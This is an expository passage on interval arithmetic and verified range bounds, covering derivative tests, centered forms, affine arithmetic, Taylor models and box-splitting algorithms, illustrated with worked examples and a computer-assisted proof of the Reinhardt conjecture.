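
If x = 0 stands for true and x = 1 for false, this polynomial P counts the false clauses at each corner of the box. It is linear in each variable separately, so its minimum lies at a corner. That minimum is 0 if the formula can be made true and at least 1 otherwise. With d clauses, we can use y(1 − P/d)ᴺ, where y is a new variable in [0, 1]. If the formula can be made true, the range of this expression is [0, 1]. Otherwise, the upper end of the range is at most (1 − 1/d)ᴺ, which is below 1/k once N is at least d ln k. N grows only in proportion to the number of clauses, so the polynomial stays short enough to write down.

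Michalak and Kreinovich prove that, unless P = NP, every fast method for computing enclosures gives different results for some pair of equivalent expressions, so the choice of expression matters whichever fast method is used. Suppose some fast method always gave equivalent expressions the same enclosure, and let z be the upper end it returns for the constant 0. Take a polynomial f whose maximum is known to be either at most 0 or at least 1; deciding which is NP-hard. Apply the method to max((z + 1)f, 0). If the maximum of f is at most 0, this function is 0 everywhere, so the method must return the upper end z again. If it is at least 1, the function reaches at least z + 1, so the upper end must be at least z + 1. Comparing the upper end with z would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

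### Many individual problems are easy

NP-hardness describes how the worst-case running time grows as problems get larger. It does not show that a particular bound is hard to prove, and it implies little about a function of two or three variables. An NP-hard problem can also have algorithms that are fast on most inputs.

Variance itself is an example. Its minimum on a box is always easy to compute. For the maximum, *The algorithm by Ferson et al. is surprisingly fast* (Černý, Rada and Sokol, 2019) analyzes an algorithm that first shrinks each of the n input intervals to 1/n of its width around its midpoint. If at most ω of the shrunken intervals share a common point, the algorithm runs in O(n log n + n · 2^ω) time. In the partition examples, every interval is centered at 0, so all n shrunken intervals contain 0 and the bound is exponential in n.

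Ordinary data are usually more spread out. Černý and colleagues draw the midpoints and widths independently at random from fairly general distributions. The average running time then grows almost linearly, more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε > 0. The probability of an exponential running time falls faster than exponentially as n grows.

Narrow input intervals help for a much wider class of functions. In *If Input Intervals Are Small Enough*, Lakeyev and Kreinovich (1995) consider any function built from the four basic arithmetic operations, on a bounded region where it is finite. They prove that a fast algorithm finds the exact range on almost all sufficiently small boxes in that region. The algorithm encloses the function's derivatives and checks whether each one keeps the same sign throughout the box.

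## Using derivatives to tighten a bound

If a function never falls as x goes from a to b, its range is [f(a), f(b)], however often x occurs in the formula. To use this fact in a proof, a program must show that the derivative is never negative throughout the interval. Interval arithmetic can do this because the derivative also has a formula, and the program can bound it in the same pass as the function.

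### Computing the derivative alongside the value

Interval automatic differentiation stores two intervals for each part u of an expression: an enclosure U of its value and an enclosure U′ of its derivative. The variable x starts with the pair (X, 1), and a constant k starts with (k, 0). Each operation then combines the pairs by the usual rules of calculus:

| Expression | Value | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
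| u + v | U + V | U′ + V′ |
| u − v | U − V | U′ − V′ |
| u · v | U · V | U′ · V + U · V′ |
| u / v (0 not in V) | U / V | (U′ · V − U · V′) / V² |
| g(u) | g(U) | g′(U) · U′ |

The last row is the chain rule for compositions. For example, exp(u) has the derivative enclosure exp(U) · U′.

The proof that these enclosures are correct resembles that of the inclusion theorem. At a point x of the box, the derivative of u · v is u′(x)v(x) + u(x)v′(x). If u(x), v(x), u′(x) and v′(x) lie in U, V, U′ and V′ respectively, this derivative lies in U′ · V + U · V′. With several variables, the program stores one derivative enclosure for each variable.

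On [0, 1], interval arithmetic still bounds x − x by [−1, 1], but it computes the derivative exactly. Each x has derivative 1, a single number rather than an interval, so the subtraction gives 1 − 1 = 0. A function whose derivative is 0 throughout an interval is constant there, so its value at any one point gives its whole range. At x = 0 the value is 0 − 0 = 0, which proves that the range is the single point 0.

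For x(1 − x), the factors x and 1 − x have the value and derivative pairs (X, 1) and (1 − X, −1), so the product rule gives the derivative enclosure (1 − X) − X. On [0.4, 0.5] this is [0.5, 0.6] − [0.4, 0.5] = [0, 0.2].

The rules require the derivative to exist, and some functions, such as the square root at 0, have no finite derivative at certain points. *Automatic Differentiation via Intervals*, the documentation of a module for the proof assistant Lean, describes a separate evaluator that handles reciprocals, logarithms and square roots and checks that their inputs are valid. The module includes formal proofs that both intervals in each pair are correct.

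### The monotonicity test

The monotonicity test checks the sign of the derivative's enclosure, F′([a, b]). If every number in it is at least 0, the range of f over [a, b] is [f(a), f(b)]. If every number is at most 0, the range is [f(b), f(a)]. In either case, the program only has to evaluate f at the points a and b, where all the error comes from rounding, even if the formula repeats a variable.

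Scholz (2011), in *Theoretical rate of convergence for interval inclusion functions*, gives the example f(x) = x² − 2x on [1, 2]. The natural interval extension gives [1, 4] − [2, 4] = [−3, 2]. The derivative, 2x − 2, lies in [0, 2], so f never decreases and its range is [f(1), f(2)] = [−1, 0].

The test succeeds even though the two occurrences of x have opposite effects, because it depends only on their combined effect.

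With several variables, the program checks the sign of each partial derivative, which measures the effect of changing one variable while the others stay fixed. If the partial derivative for x₁ is never negative on the box, the function has a minimum with x₁ at its lower limit and a maximum with x₁ at its upper limit. If no partial derivative changes sign on the box, the function's values at two corners give its exact range. If only some partial derivatives keep one sign, the program fixes the corresponding variables at the appropriate limits and encloses the function's range over the other variables, once for the minimum and once for the maximum.

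Fixing one variable can also make the derivative test succeed for another. For x₁³ − x₁x₂, the polynomial that no rewriting makes exact on every box, the natural extension gives [−3, 1] when x₁ is in [0, 1] and x₂ is in [1, 3]. The partial derivative for x₂ is −x₁, which is never positive on this box, so the minimum occurs at x₂ = 3 and the maximum at x₂ = 1. The partial derivative for x₁ is 3x₁² − x₂. Its enclosure, [−3, 2], includes both positive and negative values, so at first the test fails for x₁.

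With x₂ = 3, however, that derivative becomes 3x₁² − 3, which lies in [−3, 0], so the minimum is at x₁ = 1, where the function equals −2. For the maximum, the remaining function is x₁³ − x₁. Its derivative changes sign, but factoring the function as x₁(x₁² − 1) gives [0, 1] × [−1, 0] = [−1, 0], so the upper bound is 0. The bounds −2 and 0 are both exact.

### The mean value form

When the derivative changes sign, or when its enclosure is too wide to show that it doesn't, the derivative can still limit how far f moves from a known value. The mean value form chooses a point c in X, usually the midpoint, and computes

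f(c) + F′(X)(X − c).

To prove that this interval encloses the range, take any x in X. By the mean value theorem, some point ξ between c and x satisfies f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ)(x − c). We don't know ξ, but it lies in X, so f′(ξ) lies in F′(X). Since x − c lies in X − c, the value f(x) lies in the computed interval.

In several variables, the form adds one product for each variable. Each product is the enclosure of that variable's partial derivative times the difference between the variable's interval and its coordinate of c. The proof applies the one-variable theorem along the line segment from c to x, which stays inside the box.

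For f(x) = x(1 − x) on X = [0.4, 0.5], the midpoint is c = 0.45 and f(c) = 0.2475. The derivative lies in [0, 0.2] and X − c is [−0.05, 0.05], so the mean value form is 0.2475 + [−0.01, 0.01] = [0.2375, 0.2575]. The natural extension is [0.4, 0.5] × [0.5, 0.6] = [0.2, 0.3]. The mean value form proves that x(1 − x) ≤ 0.26, but the natural extension does not. Because the derivative is never negative, the monotonicity test gives the exact range, [f(0.4), f(0.5)] = [0.24, 0.25].

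Intersecting two mean value forms, one with c at each endpoint, gives the same answer. With c = 0.4 the form gives 0.24 + [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.1] = [0.24, 0.26], and with c = 0.5 it gives [0.23, 0.25]. The intersection is the exact range, [0.24, 0.25]. Neumaier calls this a bicentered form and notes that it is often exact on narrow boxes far from any stationary point (a point where the derivative is 0).

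The bound can be tightened further by replacing the derivative with the slope from c to x, which is (f(x) − f(c))/(x − c). For x(1 − x) this simplifies to 1 − c − x. On [0.4, 0.5] with c = 0.45, the slope lies in [0.05, 0.15], which gives the enclosure [0.24, 0.255]. The slope's interval is narrower than the derivative's, [0, 0.2], because it only has to contain the average steepness between c and each x, not the steepness at every point of X. Enclosures of this kind, including the mean value form, are called centered forms.

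On [0, 1] the mean value form does much worse. The midpoint is 0.5, with f(0.5) = 0.25, and the derivative's enclosure is [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The form gives 0.25 + [−1, 1] × [−0.5, 0.5] = [−0.25, 0.75], which has width 1, the same as the natural extension [0, 1]. The mean value form has the tighter upper bound and the natural extension has the exact lower bound, so their intersection, [0, 0.75], is narrower than either. It is still three times as wide as the range, [0, 0.25], and does not prove that x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3.

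### How quickly the excess width shrinks

The convergence order of a method describes how its excess width shrinks as boxes get smaller. Neumaier defines a method as having order s if its excess width is at most C · wˢ for every box inside a fixed region, where w ≤ 1 is the width of the box's widest interval and C is the same for all the boxes. The natural interval extension normally has order one and the mean value form has order two. Halving w therefore cuts the guaranteed limit on the excess width to a half for the natural extension and to a quarter for the mean value form.

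For example, take x(1 − x) on an interval inside [0, 0.5] with width w and midpoint m. The natural extension has excess width 2mw, and the mean value form has excess width w². At m = 0.45, reducing w from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the excess width from 0.09 to 0.009 for the natural extension and from 0.01 to 0.0001 for the mean value form.

The following argument shows why the mean value form has order two. Let M be the largest absolute value in F′(X), let D be the width of F′(X), and let c be the midpoint of X = [a, b]. The interval X − c is [−w/2, w/2], so the mean value form has width Mw. The range has width at least |f(b) − f(a)|, which equals |f′(ξ)|w for some ξ in X. Since F′(X) has width D and contains both f′(ξ) and a number of absolute value M, |f′(ξ)| is at least M − D. The excess width is therefore at most Mw − (M − D)w = Dw. For well-behaved functions, D is at most some constant times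 w, so the excess width is at most that constant times w².

The program already has D and w, so it can compute this limit on the excess width with almost no extra work. For x(1 − x) on [0.4, 0.5], the limit is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the true excess width is 0.01. Neumaier proves a version for several variables and recommends using it to decide whether a method that needs more computation is worth trying.

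Scholz proves the same two orders for a slightly different quantity, the gap between a computed lower bound and the function's value at a chosen point of the box. Both results require that the functions involved not become infinitely steep, as the square root does near 0. On [h, 3h], the natural extension of √x − √x has a width of about 1.46√h, which shrinks more slowly than h.

### Where derivatives help least

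A convergence order describes how a bound behaves on small boxes, not wide ones. The mean value form allows for the function's steepest slope all the way from c to the ends of the box. The slope hardly changes on a narrow box, so this widens the bound only slightly, but the bound can be much too loose on a wide box if the function is steep in only one small part.

Neumaier gives the example 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1], whose range is about [0.476, 1.003]. The natural extension gives about [0.476, 1.111], and its lower end is exact. The centered form with slopes gives about [−0.22, 2.22], which is nearly four times as wide as the natural extension's result. The paper has [−1/9, 19/9] because of a small arithmetic slip. The term 100x² makes even an interval of width 0.2 wide for this function.

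Near a stationary point, the mean value form can remain much wider than the range, even on a narrow interval. For example, x(1 − x) peaks at 0.5, and its range on [0.5 − r, 0.5 + r] is [0.25 − r², 0.25], which has width r². The derivative lies in [−2r, 2r], so the mean value form gives [0.25 − 2r², 0.25 + 2r²], which has width 4r². This is four times the width of the range however small r is, because the range and the excess width both shrink in proportion to r². Away from stationary points, the range shrinks only in proportion to w, so the excess width becomes negligible beside it.

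For proving a bound, the absolute error matters more than this ratio. To prove x(1 − x) ≤ 0.26 around the peak, the mean value form needs 2r² ≤ 0.01, so r can be as large as 0.07. The natural extension gives the upper end (0.5 + r)², so r must be below 0.01. The derivative lets us use boxes about seven times as wide, so splitting an interval takes fewer of them. Neither method proves the exact bound 0.25 on any interval with the peak inside it.

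This failure is unavoidable for the mean value form. Alefeld (1984) proves in *The Centered Form and the Mean Value Form* that, with c at the midpoint, the form can equal the range of a non-constant function only if the function reaches its minimum and maximum only at the endpoints of the interval. Suppose f has its minimum at u and its maximum at v. By the mean value theorem, the range has width at most M|v − u|, while the form has width Mw. These widths can be equal only if |v − u| = w, so u and v must be opposite endpoints. The converse is false, since x(1 − x) on [0.4, 0.5] has its extremes at the endpoints, but the mean value form is twice as wide as the range.

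The derivative's formula can also repeat a variable, which makes its enclosure too wide. Alefeld uses the function x³ − 3x² + 3x on [0.9, 1.1]. It equals 1 + (x − 1)³, so it rises throughout the interval and has the range [0.999, 1.001]. Automatic differentiation of the first expression gives 3X² − 6X + 3 = [−1.17, 1.23], although the true derivative, 3(x − 1)², stays within [0, 0.03]. Because the computed enclosure contains negative numbers, the monotonicity test fails, and the mean value form gives only [0.877, 1.123].

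That is still much narrower than the natural extension, which gives [−0.201, 2.201]. But if we rewrite the derivative as 3(x − 1)², its enclosure is [0, 0.03], so the monotonicity test gives the exact range. Rewriting a derivative can therefore be as useful as rewriting the original expression. Splitting the interval also narrows the derivative's enclosure.

### Affine arithmetic

Derivatives recover information about repeated variables that plain interval arithmetic discards. Affine arithmetic keeps some of that information during the calculation. It stores each quantity as a number plus multiples of noise symbols, each standing for an unknown number in [−1, 1]. For example, a variable x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is a noise symbol. Another quantity that depends on x contains the same e, so the program can cancel terms in e when it combines the two.

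For x − x, the calculation is (0.5 + 0.5e) − (0.5 + 0.5e) = 0, which is exact. Addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant are always exact, because the result is again a number plus multiples of symbols such as e.

Multiplying two quantities produces products of symbols, which this format cannot store. *Extensions of Affine Arithmetic* (Messine, 2002) gives the usual rule. The program keeps the constant and the terms with a single symbol, and replaces the rest with one new noise symbol. To get the new symbol's coefficient, it sums the absolute values of each quantity's coefficients and multiplies the two sums. The discarded part never exceeds this coefficient in absolute value, so the enclosure remains correct.

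For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the factors are 0.5 + 0.5e and 0.5 − 0.5e. In their product, the constant is 0.25, the terms in e cancel, and the new symbol e₂ has the coefficient 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The result, 0.25 + 0.25e₂, has the range [0, 0.5]. This is half as wide as the range from the natural extension, and it proves an upper bound of 0.5 but not one of 0.3.

The remaining excess comes from affine arithmetic's multiplication rule. The exact product is 0.25 − 0.25e², and −e² lies in [−1, 0], but the rule replaces −e² with a new symbol that ranges over [−1, 1]. The same loss affects squares. For x in [−2, 2], multiplying x by itself in affine arithmetic gives [−4, 4], while interval squaring gives [0, 4].

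Messine fixes this by adding one symbol that ranges over [0, 1] and another that ranges over [−1, 0]. For x(10 − x) on [4, 6], the natural extension gives [16, 36] and standard affine arithmetic gives [24, 26]. The version with the extra symbols gives [24, 25], the exact range. Writing the function as 10x − x² widens the natural extension's result to [4, 44] but doesn't change the affine results.

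Each multiplication of two varying quantities adds a noise symbol, so long calculations become slow. Messine's versions combine these errors into a fixed number of symbols, which saves memory but loses some cancellation. If y is x · x, standard affine arithmetic gives y − y = 0 because both copies of y contain the same error symbol. With combined errors, the program has to add the two error terms as if they were independent.

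Whether affine arithmetic is better than centered forms was unclear in 2002. Neumaier wrote that October that the published comparisons were only with plain interval evaluation, so no one could judge its merits against centered forms with slopes. Messine's paper, which appeared the following month, compares affine methods with forms based on derivatives and reports that the new versions often give better bounds on some polynomial examples. It does not include the slope-based forms that Neumaier had in mind. (Verifiers for neural networks use related linear bounds on neurons.)

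### Taylor models

A Taylor model extends this idea from linear expressions to polynomials. It represents a function f on a box by a polynomial P in x − c and an error interval E that contains f(x) − P(x − c) for every x in the box. To add two models, the program adds their polynomials and their error intervals. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials and keeps the terms up to a chosen degree. It then encloses the higher-degree terms, and all products that involve an error interval, in the new error interval.

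For x(1 − x) on [0, 1] with c = 0.5, the factors are 0.5 + s and 0.5 − s. A model of degree 2 stores their product, 0.25 − s², with no error. Since s lies in [−0.5, 0.5], s² lies in [0, 0.25], and the model gives the exact range, [0, 0.25]. This proves that x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3 on [0, 1] without completing the square by hand.

| Enclosure of x(1 − x) | On [0.4, 0.5] | On [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Natural interval extension | [0.2, 0.3] | [0, 1] |
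| Mean value form | [0.2375, 0.2575] | [−0.25, 0.75] |
| Centered form with slopes | [0.24, 0.255] | [0, 0.5] |
| Affine arithmetic | [0.24, 0.255] | [0, 0.5] |
| Taylor model of degree 2 | [0.24, 0.2525] | [0, 0.25] |
| Exact range | [0.24, 0.25] | [0, 0.25] |

Neumaier traces the method to Oscar Lanford, who used it around 1980 in a computer-assisted proof of the Feigenbaum conjecture, which concerns how simple systems become chaotic. From 1996, Martin Berz, Kyoko Makino and their colleagues developed and popularised the version known as Taylor models.

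Neumaier considers cancellation the main strength of Taylor expansions with error intervals. The function 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²) is 0 for every x between −1 and 1. On [−0.1, 0.1], its natural extension gives about [−0.202, 0.222], and the centered form with slopes gives about [−0.040, 0.040]. A Taylor expansion of degree 3 gives about [−0.0002, 0.0002], because the polynomial parts of the three fractions cancel exactly and leave only the small error intervals.

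When there is little cancellation, a Taylor model improves only slightly on the centered form. For 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) on the same interval, half the width of the range is about 0.076. The natural extension gives 0.126, the centered form with slopes gives 0.087, and a Taylor model gives about 0.08. Neumaier concludes that such a small improvement does not justify the extra computation. A polynomial of degree 10 in six variables can have 8,008 coefficients, and the program has to update them at every operation.

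Taylor models can make an enclosure wider. Because x appears only once in (1 + x)⁴, interval arithmetic gives its exact range on [−0.1, 0.1], about [0.656, 1.464]. The expanded polynomial repeats x, and evaluating it with interval arithmetic gives about [0.536, 1.464]. For 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1], raising the degree of the Taylor model widens the enclosure because the Taylor series does not converge at the endpoints.

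A program that uses a Taylor model must still bound the range of the model's polynomial. Plain interval evaluation of that polynomial has only order two, whatever its degree, so the difficulty near stationary points remains. To reach order three, the program can compute the exact range of the terms up to degree 2 and use interval arithmetic for the rest, but the known methods for the quadratic part can take time exponential in the number of variables. Neumaier takes this suggestion from Makino's thesis and cites a theorem by Cornelius and Lohner which implies that it reaches order three, although Messine writes that no enclosure of order three is known. Neumaier also cites a proof by Kreinovich that achieving such accuracy in general is NP-hard.

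The most impressive application in Neumaier's review is a guaranteed calculation of an asteroid's path. COSY, a program from Berz's group, computed ten years of the path using a complicated model of the solar system. An older program called AWA could compute only one year of a much simpler problem. On that simpler problem, COSY was over 1,000 times slower than AWA but about 10,000 times more accurate.

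Taylor models reduce wrapping, the growth in width that comes from repeatedly enclosing results in boxes, because the polynomial can follow a curved set of possible positions. Neumaier rejects Berz's claim that they practically eliminate it, because each step still encloses the error term in a box. Under repeated rotation, that box grows as fast as it would in plain interval arithmetic. Neumaier attributes the asteroid result partly to another technique, shrink wrapping, which absorbs the error into the polynomial part. He expects shrink wrapping to work poorly for some other systems, including simple ones with an unstable equilibrium.

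### Derivatives in the proof of the Reinhardt conjecture

*A proof of the Reinhardt conjecture* (Xue, November 2026) uses many of these methods together to prove a conjecture from 1934. Karl Reinhardt asked which convex shape, among those that look the same after a half turn, is worst at filling the plane when all copies have the same orientation and sit on a regular grid. He conjectured that the answer is a regular octagon with its corners rounded off by arcs of hyperbolas, whose best packing covers about 90.24% of the plane.

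Thomas Hales and Koundinya Vajjha had already shown that the boundary of a worst shape consists of finitely many straight and hyperbolic pieces. Xue limits how many arcs the boundary can have and then rules out most arrangements. Six types remain, labelled R01 to R06, three with eight arcs and three with nine. The AI model ChatGPT 6.1 Sol carried out the proofs that exclude these six types.

Five numbers describe a shape of type R01, R02 or R03, so the candidates of each type lie in a five-dimensional region. The program covers this region with boxes and has to find a contradiction on each one. For example, it can prove that every shape in the box has too high a packing density. Twice the packing density is about 1.804828 for the octagon, and it cannot be higher for a worst shape. The proof uses 1.80483 as its threshold, so a box is finished once a lower bound on twice the density exceeds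 that number.

The program computes these bounds with centered Taylor enclosures. It encloses the function and its lower derivatives at the center of the box, and encloses the derivatives of the highest order over the whole box. With first derivatives only, this is the mean value form. For R02 and R03, the proof also uses a second-order version:

f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + ½F″(X)(x − c)²

This is the one-variable form. With five variables, F″(X) becomes a table of second derivatives. The program can intersect the resulting interval with the one from the natural interval extension, as we did for x(1 − x) on [0, 1].

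The program has often established that the candidates occupy only part of a box, and it may use this to narrow an enclosure of a value. But Xue's proof requires the derivative enclosures to cover the original function on the whole box, because the mean value theorem uses the derivative at some point on the straight line from c to a candidate, and that point may not be a candidate.

The proof also applies the monotonicity test to only some of a quantity's variables. One intermediate quantity, b, depends on x, y and a. Algebra shows that b never falls as x rises and never rises as y rises. The program therefore computes the lower bound of b from the smallest x and the largest y, and the upper bound from the largest x and the smallest y. The proof does not establish whether b rises or falls with a, so the program uses the full interval for a in both calculations.

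An R01 shape can become the octagon if four of its eight arcs shrink to nothing. Near the octagon, the cost is below the threshold of 1.80483, so no correct lower bound can exceed that threshold. Xue therefore also uses derivatives to show that these shapes cannot be minimizers. At a minimizer of type R01, every derivative of the cost must be 0, because each of the five coordinates can move slightly in either direction.

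Four of the coordinates describe the shape of the arcs, and the fifth, t, is an angular parameter. In the region near the octagon, each shape coordinate ranges over [0, 1/5] and t ranges over [3/8, 5/8]. The program proves that the four derivatives of the cost with respect to the shape coordinates always add up to more than 1/250. So the derivatives cannot all be 0, and lowering the four coordinates together would reduce the cost.

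To avoid dividing by an interval that might contain 0, the program bounds this sum multiplied by Δ², where Δ is a positive quantity from the cost formula. The product always exceeds 0.007 and Δ stays below 1.3, so the sum exceeds 0.007/1.3², or about 0.0041. The program covers half of the region with ten strips in t, without splitting the four shape coordinates, and a symmetry covers the other half.

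This argument does not apply to R02 and R03, where the proof uses derivatives only to bound values. The complete calculations involve 955,790 numerical checks for R01, 15,310,123 boxes for R02 and 10,100,416 boxes for R03.

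## Splitting the input, and what it costs

When a calculation on a whole box fails to prove a bound, a program can cut the box into smaller boxes and repeat the calculation on each. The usual cut, called bisection, halves one of the box's intervals. Enclosures normally get tighter as boxes shrink, so repeated cutting can prove bounds that a single calculation cannot. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

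### The algorithm

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) ≤ b for every x in a box. The program keeps a list of boxes that it still has to check:

1. Put the whole box on the list.
2. Take a box off the list and compute an enclosure of f on it.
3. If the upper end of the enclosure is at most b, the bound holds on this box, so discard it.
4. Otherwise, compute f at one point of the box, usually the midpoint. If the value exceeds b, stop, because this point is a counterexample.
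5. If the point is not a counterexample, bisect the box and put both halves on the list. If the box has already reached the depth limit (the largest number of cuts allowed), set it aside as undecided instead.
6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

If the list runs out and no box is undecided, the bound holds on the whole original box. The two halves of a bisected box share the cut, so no point falls between them. The computer may round the midpoint, as long as both halves use the same rounded number. Every point x of the original box therefore lies in at least one discarded piece. By the inclusion theorem, f(x) lies in the enclosure computed for that piece, and the upper end of that enclosure is at most b.

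Rounding also affects step 4. Evaluating f at a point with outward rounding gives a very narrow interval, and the point is a proven counterexample only if the lower end of that interval exceeds b.

If some boxes remain undecided, the program has neither proved nor refuted the bound, but the user knows which boxes they are and can try a tighter enclosure or more cuts there.

Without a depth limit, the algorithm eventually proves or disproves any bound b that differs from the true maximum, provided that f is continuous, the excess width shrinks to zero with the boxes, and the program cuts larger boxes before smaller ones. If b is above the maximum, the excess width eventually becomes smaller than the difference between them, and every box passes step 3. If b is below the maximum, f exceeds b in a small region around its highest point, and the midpoint of some box eventually falls in that region.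 If b equals the maximum, the algorithm may run forever.

Brucker, Cameron-Burke and Stell, in *Formally Verified Interval Arithmetic and Its Application to Program Verification*, give a computer-checked proof that splitting converges. Their theorem requires the function to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

### How many pieces x(1 − x) needs

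On a piece [p, q] of [0, 1], the natural interval extension of x(1 − x) has upper end q(1 − p). If we cut [0, 1] into an even number N of equal pieces, the largest of these upper ends is 1/4 + 1/(2N). It occurs on the two pieces that meet at the peak, x = 1/2.

| Equal pieces | Upper bound for x(1 − x) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.3125 |
| 16 | 0.28125 |
| 32 | 0.265625 |
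| 64 | 0.2578125 |

Splitting the input into 16 pieces is enough to prove that x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3, and 64 pieces are enough to prove that x(1 − x) ≤ 0.26. Doubling the number of pieces halves the gap between the computed bound and the true maximum, 0.25, but no number of pieces is enough to prove the bound 0.25 itself.

How we write the expression still matters. Melquiond (2023), in *Numerical Computations and Formal Proofs*, calls bisection a brute-force approach and applies it to x − x². One cut narrows the enclosure from [−1, 1] to [−1/2, 3/4], whereas for x(1 − x) one cut gives [0, 1/2]. With N equal pieces, the upper bound for x − x² is 1/4 + 1/N, so proving the bound 0.26 by repeated halving takes 128 pieces.

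The algorithm needs fewer boxes than these equal divisions because it stops cutting a box once the bound holds there. To prove x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3, it discards [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] after two cuts, and [1/4, 3/8] and [5/8, 3/4] after three. Only the region between 3/8 and 5/8 needs pieces of width 1/16, so the proof uses 8 final boxes instead of 16.

| Bound to prove | Equal pieces, natural extension | Final boxes, natural extension | Final boxes, mean value form |
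|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.26 | 64 | 18 | 8 |
| 0.2501 | 8,192 | 232 | 14 |

The reduction in the number of boxes grows as the bound approaches the maximum, because only boxes near the peak need to be very small. The mean value form needs even fewer boxes, since its excess width shrinks with the square of the box width.

Selective cutting does not help with x − x, because all pieces of the same width give the same enclosure. After k halvings, each piece of [0, 1] has width 2⁻ᵏ and gives the enclosure [−2⁻ᵏ, 2⁻ᵏ]. Proving that x − x ≤ 0.000001 therefore takes 2²⁰ pieces, slightly more than a million. Bisection alone never proves that x − x ≤ 0, because the upper bound 2⁻ᵏ is always positive.

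### Adding the monotonicity test

Splitting [0, 1] once, at 1/2, is enough to prove the exact bound for x(1 − x) if the program also checks the sign of the derivative, (1 − x) − x. On [0, 1/2], the derivative lies in [1/2, 1] − [0, 1/2] = [0, 1], so the function never decreases and its range is [f(0), f(1/2)] = [0, 1/4]. On [1/2, 1], the derivative lies in [−1, 0], so the function never increases and its range is [f(1), f(1/2)] = [0, 1/4]. Therefore x(1 − x) ≤ 1/4 on all of [0, 1].

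This works because the cut falls exactly on the peak. On [0, 0.9], repeated halving cuts at 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, but never at 0.5, so one box always has the peak in its interior. On that box the monotonicity test fails, and neither the natural extension nor the mean value form can prove the bound 0.25. Cutting at 0.5 instead of the midpoint solves the problem.

The position of the cut matters much less when the bound is somewhat above the function's maximum. The monotonicity test handles the boxes on either side of the peak, so the program only has to make the box around the peak small enough to prove the bound there.

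### Which variable to cut

A box with several variables can be cut in several directions. One common rule is to cut the widest interval. Another, called round-robin, is to cut each variable's interval in turn.

A third rule uses derivatives. For each variable, the program multiplies the width of its interval by the largest absolute value in the enclosure of the corresponding partial derivative. This product, called the smear value, is an upper bound on how much the function can change when only that variable changes. The program cuts the interval of the variable with the largest smear value.

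Take x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂/100 with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 2]. The variable x₂ has the wider interval, but it occurs only once, and cutting its interval removes none of the excess width. The smear values are 1 for x₁ and 0.02 for x₂, so the derivative rule correctly cuts x₁. But if we replace x₂/100 with 100x₂, the smear value of x₂ rises to 200 and the same rule cuts x₂, which still removes no excess width. A smear value can be large because the function itself varies a lot with that variable, rather than because of the dependency problem.

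Xu and colleagues review these rules for programs that solve equations by splitting, and describe the best choice of variable as an open question. Some programs start with round-robin and shift towards the smear rule, which works better on small boxes, as the boxes shrink. Others try a cut in every direction and keep the one that makes the most progress over the next few steps. In experiments comparing this lookahead method with the widest-interval rule and a smear rule, none of the three was consistently best on the larger problems.

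### Which box to cut next

When the program tries to prove a fixed bound that is true, it ends with the same final boxes whatever order it processes them in, because whether it has to cut a box depends only on the enclosure for that box. Depth-first order, which finishes one half of a box before starting the other, needs the least memory. With a depth limit of 15, the list never holds more than 16 boxes. If the bound is false, the program may find a counterexample sooner with a different order.

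The order in which boxes are cut matters more when the program has to find the actual minimum or maximum. The Moore–Skelboe algorithm finds a minimum by working in best-first order, always cutting the box whose enclosure has the smallest lower end. van Emden and Moa, in *Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic*, explain why this gives a valid lower bound at every stage. The boxes on the list cover the original box, and no function value on a box is below the lower end of its enclosure, so the smallest lower end on the list is a lower bound for the function over the whole original box. To improve that bound, the program has to cut the box that produced it.

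For x(x − 1) on [0, 1], whose minimum is −1/4, the first enclosure has lower end −1. After one cut, both halves have lower end −1/2. The algorithm cuts each of them again, which gives lower ends of −1/4, −3/8, −3/8 and −1/4 for the four quarters. From then on it cuts only the two middle quarters and their pieces, because the box with the smallest lower end always lies nearer the minimum than [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] do.

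If the program has found a point where the function equals v, it can also discard any box whose enclosure lies entirely above v, because that box cannot contain the minimum. Methods that combine cutting with such comparisons are called branch-and-bound methods. Discarding boxes saves memory, and van Emden and Moa consider memory the main limitation of these algorithms. Neveu, Trombettoni and Araya, in *Node Selection Strategies in Interval Branch and Bound Algorithms*, propose alternatives to the standard best-first order for processing boxes.

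The search usually stops when the interval known to contain the minimum is narrow enough. If the user asks for more accuracy than the computer's numbers allow, the program may reach a box that it cannot cut, because the computer can't represent any number between its endpoints. One version by van Emden and Moa, which they call the Consolation Prize Algorithm, then stops and returns the best lower bound possible with that expression and arithmetic.

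Madsen and Skelboe write in *The Early Days of Interval Global Optimization* that Moore first described using interval arithmetic for global optimization, the search for a function's overall minimum or maximum, in a 1962 technical report from Stanford. Moore's 1966 book made the technique widely known and described splitting a box into equal parts to approximate the range. In 1974, Skelboe published a more efficient algorithm that splits only the parts that affect the ends of the computed range. In 1976, Moore combined Skelboe's algorithm with the monotonicity test, centered forms and an interval version of Newton's method. In 1979, Skelboe used a version with the monotonicity test to find the worst-case behaviour of two electrical filters with three and four uncertain components.

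### The cost in several variables

Halving the range of each of n inputs k times produces 2ⁿᵏ boxes. Six halvings per input give 64 boxes with one input, 4,096 with two, about a billion with five, and about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ with ten. A computer that checked a million boxes a second would need more than 36,000 years for ten inputs.

The number of boxes can limit a calculation after only a few halvings of each coordinate. The proof of the Reinhardt conjecture needed 15 million boxes for shapes of type R02, even though its program used derivatives to tighten the bounds. With five coordinates, halving each one four times gives about a million boxes, and halving each a fifth time gives about 34 million.

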